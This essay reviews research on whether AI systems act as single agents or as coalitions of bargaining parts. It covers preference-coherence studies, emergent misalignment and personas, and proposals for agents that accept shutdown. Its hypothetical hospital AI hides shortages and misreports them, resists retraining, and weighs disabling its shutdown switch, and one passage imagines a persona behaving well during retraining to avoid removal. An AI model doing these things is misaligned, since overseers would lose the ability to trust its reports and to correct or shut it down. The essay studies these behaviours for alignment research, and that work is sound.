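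### Cells, kidneys and the man o' war

Ngo also points out that animals consist of cells, each of which we can view as a subagent. Since animals in turn form groups, this suggests the nested structure he has in mind.

Wyeth replied that there is a simpler reason why animals have many cells. A cell takes in food and gets rid of waste through its surface. A cell of the same shape but ten times as wide would have 100 times the surface and 1,000 times the volume, so it would have only a tenth as much surface to supply each unit of volume. This would be a good reason to have many small cells even in an animal that never learned anything. Wyeth added that computers don't face the same limit, and that their transistors aren't agents.

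The argument explains why cells are small, but not whether they have separate interests. Cancer suggests they can. Tissue short of oxygen normally releases a chemical signal that makes new blood vessels grow towards it. In many kidney cancers, a mutation makes the cells send this signal even when they have plenty of oxygen. They gain a blood supply by misreporting their condition, which meets the rough test for separate interests. But this harms the body, which has evolved several ways to stop or kill such cells. Animals seem to function well largely because they keep conflicts between their cells under control.

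Healthy kidneys are a problem for the nested picture too. Wyeth credits Garrabrant with observing that a kidney looks less like an independent agent than a cell does. One likely reason is that cells reproduce and kidneys don't, so kidneys have had little opportunity to evolve goals of their own. Ngo could answer that his theory doesn't need an agent at every level of anatomy. According to *Notes on Compositional Agency*, the biologist Michael Levin sees no sharp line between agents and other things, and thinks intelligent systems consist of slightly less intelligent ones. The kidney doesn't fit this pattern well either, since it seems much less intelligent than the person it belongs to.

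Groups of people may also differ from minds in how fast their parts communicate. According to a conjecture in the same notes, human groups of more than about 1,000 members communicate too slowly to agree on complex values, so they fall back on the simple goal of keeping the group going. The parts of a brain exchange information much faster. If the conjecture is right, what holds for a country or a large company may not hold for one person's mind.

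Wyeth's main example is the Portuguese man o' war. Some members of the colony form the float that keeps it at the surface, while others sting prey, digest it or reproduce. They work together so well that, in his view, we can treat the colony as a single animal that sails around and catches prey. He thinks this is typical of tight coalitions in biology.

The man o' war shows that a colony can act like a unitary agent. But its members grow from a single fertilized egg, so they have the same genes, and none can survive alone. They therefore have little to bargain over, and the colony is a poor guide to what happens when subagents want different things. Since a man o' war doesn't invent concepts, it is also a poor guide to whether bargaining helps a mind invent them.

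## Which alignment failures each view predicts

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. If a system ends up with the wrong goals, the problems it causes should depend on whether it is a unitary agent or a coalition of bargaining parts.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to manage its supplies. The hospital wants patients to get what they need, but the developers rewarded the AI for keeping the number of recorded shortages low. If the AI is a unitary agent that now wants a low number, we should expect it to hide shortages in every ward whenever it can get away with it. It should also resist retraining, because a version of itself with a different goal would let the number rise. And it should become more consistent as it becomes more capable, because each shortage it fails to hide raises the number.

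If the AI is a coalition, one part might want a low shortage count while another wants to tell nurses the truth. The AI could report honestly for months, then start hiding shortages when a change in its work gives the first part more influence. Its goals would depend on its training history, because a part that developed early could secure influence over later ones. Punishing false reports might only weaken the first part, which could regain influence when conditions change. The parts might also agree to record only shortages that last more than an hour, and this bargain could break when the AI learns a distinction the bargain doesn't cover.

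| Observation | Unitary view | Coalitional view | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI resists changes to its goals | Expected | Expected, with each part protecting its own goal | Yes |
| It behaves better when it thinks people are watching | Expected | Expected | Yes |
| It pursues the same wrong goal in every situation | Expected | Expected only if one part dominates or a bargain holds | Partly |
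| Its choices become more consistent with capability | Expected | Expected only near the limit of capability | Partly |
| Its goals depend on the order of its training | Possible | Expected | Partly |
| A tendency that training removed comes back | Expected only if training merely hid it | Expected when influence shifts | Partly |
| Control passes between a few patterns of behavior, each with its own aim | Not expected | Expected | No |
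| A change in concepts makes its goals diverge | Not expected | Expected | No |

Most of the predictions overlap at least partly. For example, Ngo and Wyeth both expect agents to converge in the limit, so rising consistency counts against Ngo's view only if it comes well before superintelligence.

### Goals that resist simplification

Ngo argued earlier that as AIs become more intelligent, their goals will become more systematized, with a few simple principles replacing many specific aims. In the extreme case, the AI becomes a squiggle-maximizer, which fills the universe with copies of some simple pattern that means nothing to us. In *Coalitional agency*, he explains why AIs themselves might stop this process before it gets that far.

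He treats the drive to simplify as one more goal that has to bargain with the specific (object-level) goals. Suppose the hospital's AI aims for accurate records, full shelves and low costs, and its drive to simplify favors replacing all three with "minimize the cost per patient". The goal of accurate records would be dropped entirely, so it has a reason to oppose the change. On this view, a squiggle-maximizer appears only if the drive to simplify has overwhelming bargaining power.

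Ngo thinks even "dumb" parts could keep their influence by securing it before the others became clever, much as his childhood goals still affect what he does. Honoring an old goal also takes a smaller share of an agent's resources as those resources grow. If keeping accurate records takes 10 units of computation a day, that is half of what an agent with 20 units a day has, but only 0.001% of what an agent with a million has. He hopes AIs will treat people the same way for similar reasons, though he warns against wishful thinking.

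One objection is that developers' training changes a network whether or not its parts agree. Ngo replies that AIs may eventually influence their own training by choosing or creating the data, controlling what they explore or think about during training, or persuading people to change the process. Until they can do this, training probably does much more than bargaining to determine which goals survive. Ngo also admits that an agent would face strong pressure to break promises its earlier self had made by mistake. His tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises can't expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now.

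If he is right about bargaining, oversight could help even when the AI is able to defeat it. A part that shares human aims would gain influence if it could easily warn people about the other parts, whether or not it ever did. In the hospital, the honest part could insist on accurate records in return for not exposing past false ones. (This has a drawback, since the hospital would never learn about the past ones.)

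A unitary agent would also respond to unused oversight, because it might expect to get caught. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the AI an easy way to report its own misconduct without making others more likely to detect it. A unitary agent that wants a low number has no reason to report itself, so its behavior shouldn't change. In a coalition, an honest part could threaten to report the misconduct, which could change the AI's behavior.

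A commenter on Ngo's later proposal raised the opposing worry that agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, and so may form powerful coalitions. Everyone else, including people and AIs that share human values, would then have a reason to become such agents, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. They might do so before they understood what their own utility functions should be.

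Ngo first doubted that agents with explicit utility functions would be competitive, but then thought of human analogies suggesting they could be. If a small council were deciding the future of AI, it could win over a dictatorship by offering the dictator a seat. A democracy would find it harder to join because its citizens might not want their leader to have so much power. Ngo is still hopeful, partly because the universe has plenty of resources to share and partly because few existing agents want their goals to become much simpler. Another commenter agreed that agents can stay competitive without simplifying their goals, but wasn't convinced that the size of the universe is a reason for cooperation.

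The same pressure could operate inside one mind. If parts with simple goals make deals most easily, they may come to dominate, and the coalition could become the single-minded agent that Ngo hopes its goals would prevent.

### Whether models have one set of preferences

The best-known evidence for the unitary view comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices. Each outcome gets an average utility and a spread, and a model should choose more consistently when the averages are further apart. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 92% of the time.

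Larger models fitted this description better. An agent choosing at random would have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in 25% of sets of three outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

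These results match all three unitary predictions, but a coalition could also produce them. For example, John and David, who shared a pizza, ended up with a single ranking after they signed a contract. The questions also require the model to answer A or B, which would hide any preference gap. Detecting a gap requires making small improvements to the options, like Dana's extra dollar.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a test of this kind. If a model prefers that a town open a weekend library rather than a swimming pool, and a daily library rather than a weekend one, it should also prefer the daily library to the pool. The researchers built 100 ladders of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the last, and compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if its chance of choosing the ladder's statement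 never fell from one step to the next.

On average, the 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time. When they compared two steps on a ladder directly, they correctly chose the higher one as better 97% of the time. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%.

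However, a weakness of the test is that one small dip counts as a failure, while a model that ignores the improvements altogether passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, but also the fewest comparisons with a clear upward trend. Reasoning also made upward trends less common in all three versions of GPT-5.4. So some of the apparent gain in coherence may be a greater tendency to stick with one answer whatever the improvement.

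A model's preferences also vary with context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes moved significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. The smallest model was the most stable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least.

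A coalition whose parts take control in different contexts would behave like this, but so would a unitary agent trying to write what Reddit users or teachers expect. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the model's own preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted.

It is also unclear whether these preferences motivate anything. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94% of new choices. Each model was then asked to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

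Simply urging the models to do well produced the better work 77% of the time, so the judges could detect extra effort. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but disbelief can't be the whole explanation, because their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful. A stable ranking that doesn't affect how hard a model works is weak evidence for the unitary view's goal-directed agent, and no stronger evidence for several goal-directed parts.

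### Whether errors are systematic

An agent with one wrong goal should make the same mistake repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI errors have this pattern by asking models the same questions many times. They divided each model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from each other:

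error = bias² + variance

This rearranges the ensemble formula and replaces the ensemble's members with repeated answers from one model. For the temperature predictions of 17 and 21 degrees when the truth was 20, bias would contribute 1 to the error and variance would contribute 4. The researchers call variance's share of the error, here 80%, error-incoherence. A model that answered 30 both times would have an error-incoherence of zero.

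The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even among answers to the same question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic than smaller models' on easy questions but as varied or more so on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy.

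The researchers concluded that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Critics objected that the researchers measured incoherence as a proportion. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, although it almost never goes wrong. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of reasoning length. A long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the result may reflect the questions more than the models.

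In reply, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment. They maintained that the link with reasoning length was very robust.

None of this shows whether the varied errors come from competing parts. Suppose an AI that handles refunds for a shop grants half of one type of request and refuses the other half. It could have a generous part and a strict part that take turns in control, or be a unitary agent that finds the cases hard. The difference would show up within a single conversation. If a generous part were in control, the AI should also be generous about delivery fees and late returns, whereas random errors would be unrelated to each other. In their reply, the researchers said they hadn't studied this kind of consistency within a transcript.

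### Personas that come back

Language models learn from text by many authors, and they can imitate many characters, or personas. Developers then train them to act as a helpful assistant. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that further training on a narrow task can undermine this. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

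In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such models that is associated with morally questionable characters. They could make a model more or less misaligned by strengthening or weakening this pattern. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. Ajayi and colleagues cite a growing body of research that also links personas to stable patterns inside models.

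This looks like a suppressed part returning to power, as the coalitional view predicts. But the model could also be updating a single set of beliefs about which character it should play. Suppose it initially assigns a 99% probability to a helpful character and 1% to a malicious one, and the malicious character is ten times as likely to include insecure code in an answer. After two answers with insecure code, the probability of the malicious character is about 50%, and after three it is 91%.

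This account also explains why, in one of Betley's comparisons, the model didn't become broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. A helpful character would write that code, so the examples give no evidence of malice. On this reading the personas are hypotheses, which gain nothing from being in control. If a persona worked to regain control, for example by behaving well during retraining so that developers wouldn't remove it, that would be evidence of a real subagent.

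Lee and colleagues, whose theorems describe when agents gain from pooling, have a mathematical explanation for why bringing out a good persona might strengthen a bad one. They call the good persona Luigi and the bad one Waluigi, after two video game characters. In their model, each persona has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Raising Luigi's weight makes the model's behavior kinder. If its overall behavior must stay almost the same, another change has to offset this, which could be an increase in Waluigi's weight.

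For example, suppose there are three personas: Luigi, Waluigi and a neutral one. Raising Luigi's weight by 0.1 would move behavior 0.2 units towards kindness, but the total change can be at most 0.05 units. If Waluigi is Luigi's exact opposite, Waluigi's weight must rise by at least 0.075 to cancel the other 0.15 units. The neutral persona's weight then falls by at least 0.175.

The result depends heavily on that limit. Developers often penalize large departures from the original model, but when they train a model to be kinder, they usually want its behavior to change. With a limit of 0.2 units in this example, Waluigi wouldn't need to gain any weight. A second persona that is also kind could lose weight instead.

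Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough change to the model, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. This somewhat resembles the experiment in which researchers trained a malicious debater into a model and then suppressed it. However, hostility may be easy for a model to imitate simply because the model has to recognize hostility to avoid it, even if no part of the model wants to be hostile.

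### Keeping agents willing to shut down

The dispute also matters for a proposal to stop AIs from resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. A POST-agent can prefer one trajectory to another only if both last equally long.

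Suppose the hospital will switch off its AI either tonight or next week. The AI prefers delivering 30 boxes by tonight to 20, and 200 boxes by next week to 150. It has no preference between 30 boxes by tonight and 200 by next week. There is a 90% chance that the hospital will switch it off tonight. The AI could reduce that chance to 10% by disabling the switch, but it would then deliver 5 fewer boxes, whether it is switched off tonight or next week.

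An agent that maximized expected boxes would disable the switch, because that raises its average from 47 boxes to 178. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST-agent ignores how likely each trajectory length is. Disabling the switch would give it 25 boxes instead of 30 if the shutdown comes tonight, and 195 instead of 200 if it comes next week, so it leaves the switch alone.

To train such agents, researchers lower the reward for a trajectory length each time the agent chooses it again. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, the best policy is then to choose lengths at random and do as well as possible within each one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that an agent is most neutral when it is equally likely to end up with each length.

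In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried this on agents in simple grid worlds and on four language models. In new grid worlds, two kinds of agent were 11% and 17% more useful than agents with a conventional reward, meaning they did better at their task for each trajectory length. The language models then faced an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when they would shut down. They chose to pay in a share of answers 5 to 20 percentage points lower than conventionally trained models did, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown would bring little gain.

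These results are encouraging, but the training reduced attempts to influence shutdown without eliminating them. Choosing at random also doesn't prove that an agent has a preference gap, because an indifferent agent might do the same. The difference matters for safety because adding one box to next week's total would make an indifferent agent choose next week every time, which would give it a reason to delay its shutdown.

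The proposal also needs the gaps to last. POST has the same pattern that let John and David gain from a contract, since there is a gap between 200 boxes by next week and both 20 and 30 boxes by tonight. If one subagent wanted short trajectories and another wanted long ones, they could agree to rank 30 boxes by tonight first, 200 by next week second and 20 by tonight last. The AI would then have a reason to bring its shutdown forward in some cases and delay it in others.

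A unitary agent has no subagents to make this deal, so the proposal looks more promising for it than for a coalition. But a small change, such as later training that rewards it for finishing long projects, might still close its gaps. New concepts could also cause trouble for either kind of agent. If an AI learns that it can copy itself, it has to decide whether its trajectory ends when the first copy shuts down or when the last one does.

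### A test that would separate the views

Since many of the predictions overlap, the most useful experiment would change an agent's concepts and watch what happens to its goals. Researchers could train an AI in a simulated hospital where every empty shelf means that a patient goes without, so that one concept of "shortage" covers both. The AI would learn to avoid shortages when ordering stock, scheduling deliveries and writing reports. Then the wards would start lending each other supplies, so that a shelf could be empty while every patient had what they needed, and the AI would have to learn to distinguish empty shelves from unmet needs.

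If the AI is unitary, its goal should remain a single goal when translated. It might decide that only patients matter, or that one patient going without is as bad as 20 empty shelves, but it should apply the same weighting in all three tasks. If the AI is a coalition, its parts may end up with different goals. It might treat one patient going without as equivalent to 5 empty shelves when ordering stock and 50 when scheduling deliveries, because different parts control those decisions.

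Models already trade outcomes at different rates in different contexts, so a difference between tasks wouldn't be enough to support the coalitional view. Researchers should also measure a trade-off that the new concept doesn't affect, such as money against staff time. The coalitional view predicts that the rates for patients and shelves will differ more between tasks than the rates for money and time do.

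A sensible first step would be to try the test on agents with a known design. One agent could have a single reward for all three tasks, and another could have a separately rewarded learner for each task. If the test can't distinguish these two agents, it won't be useful on a language model whose structure is unknown. If it can, researchers could apply it to ordinary models of different sizes and to copies that learned the three tasks in a different order.

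A unitary agent might also use different rates for a while because it hadn't yet worked out what the new distinction meant for its goal. To tell which kind of agent the AI is, researchers could explain to it why the hospital cares about shortages and give it time to think. A unitary agent's rates should then converge. In a coalition, the part that orders stock might keep its own rate and start exaggerating how much empty shelves harm patients.
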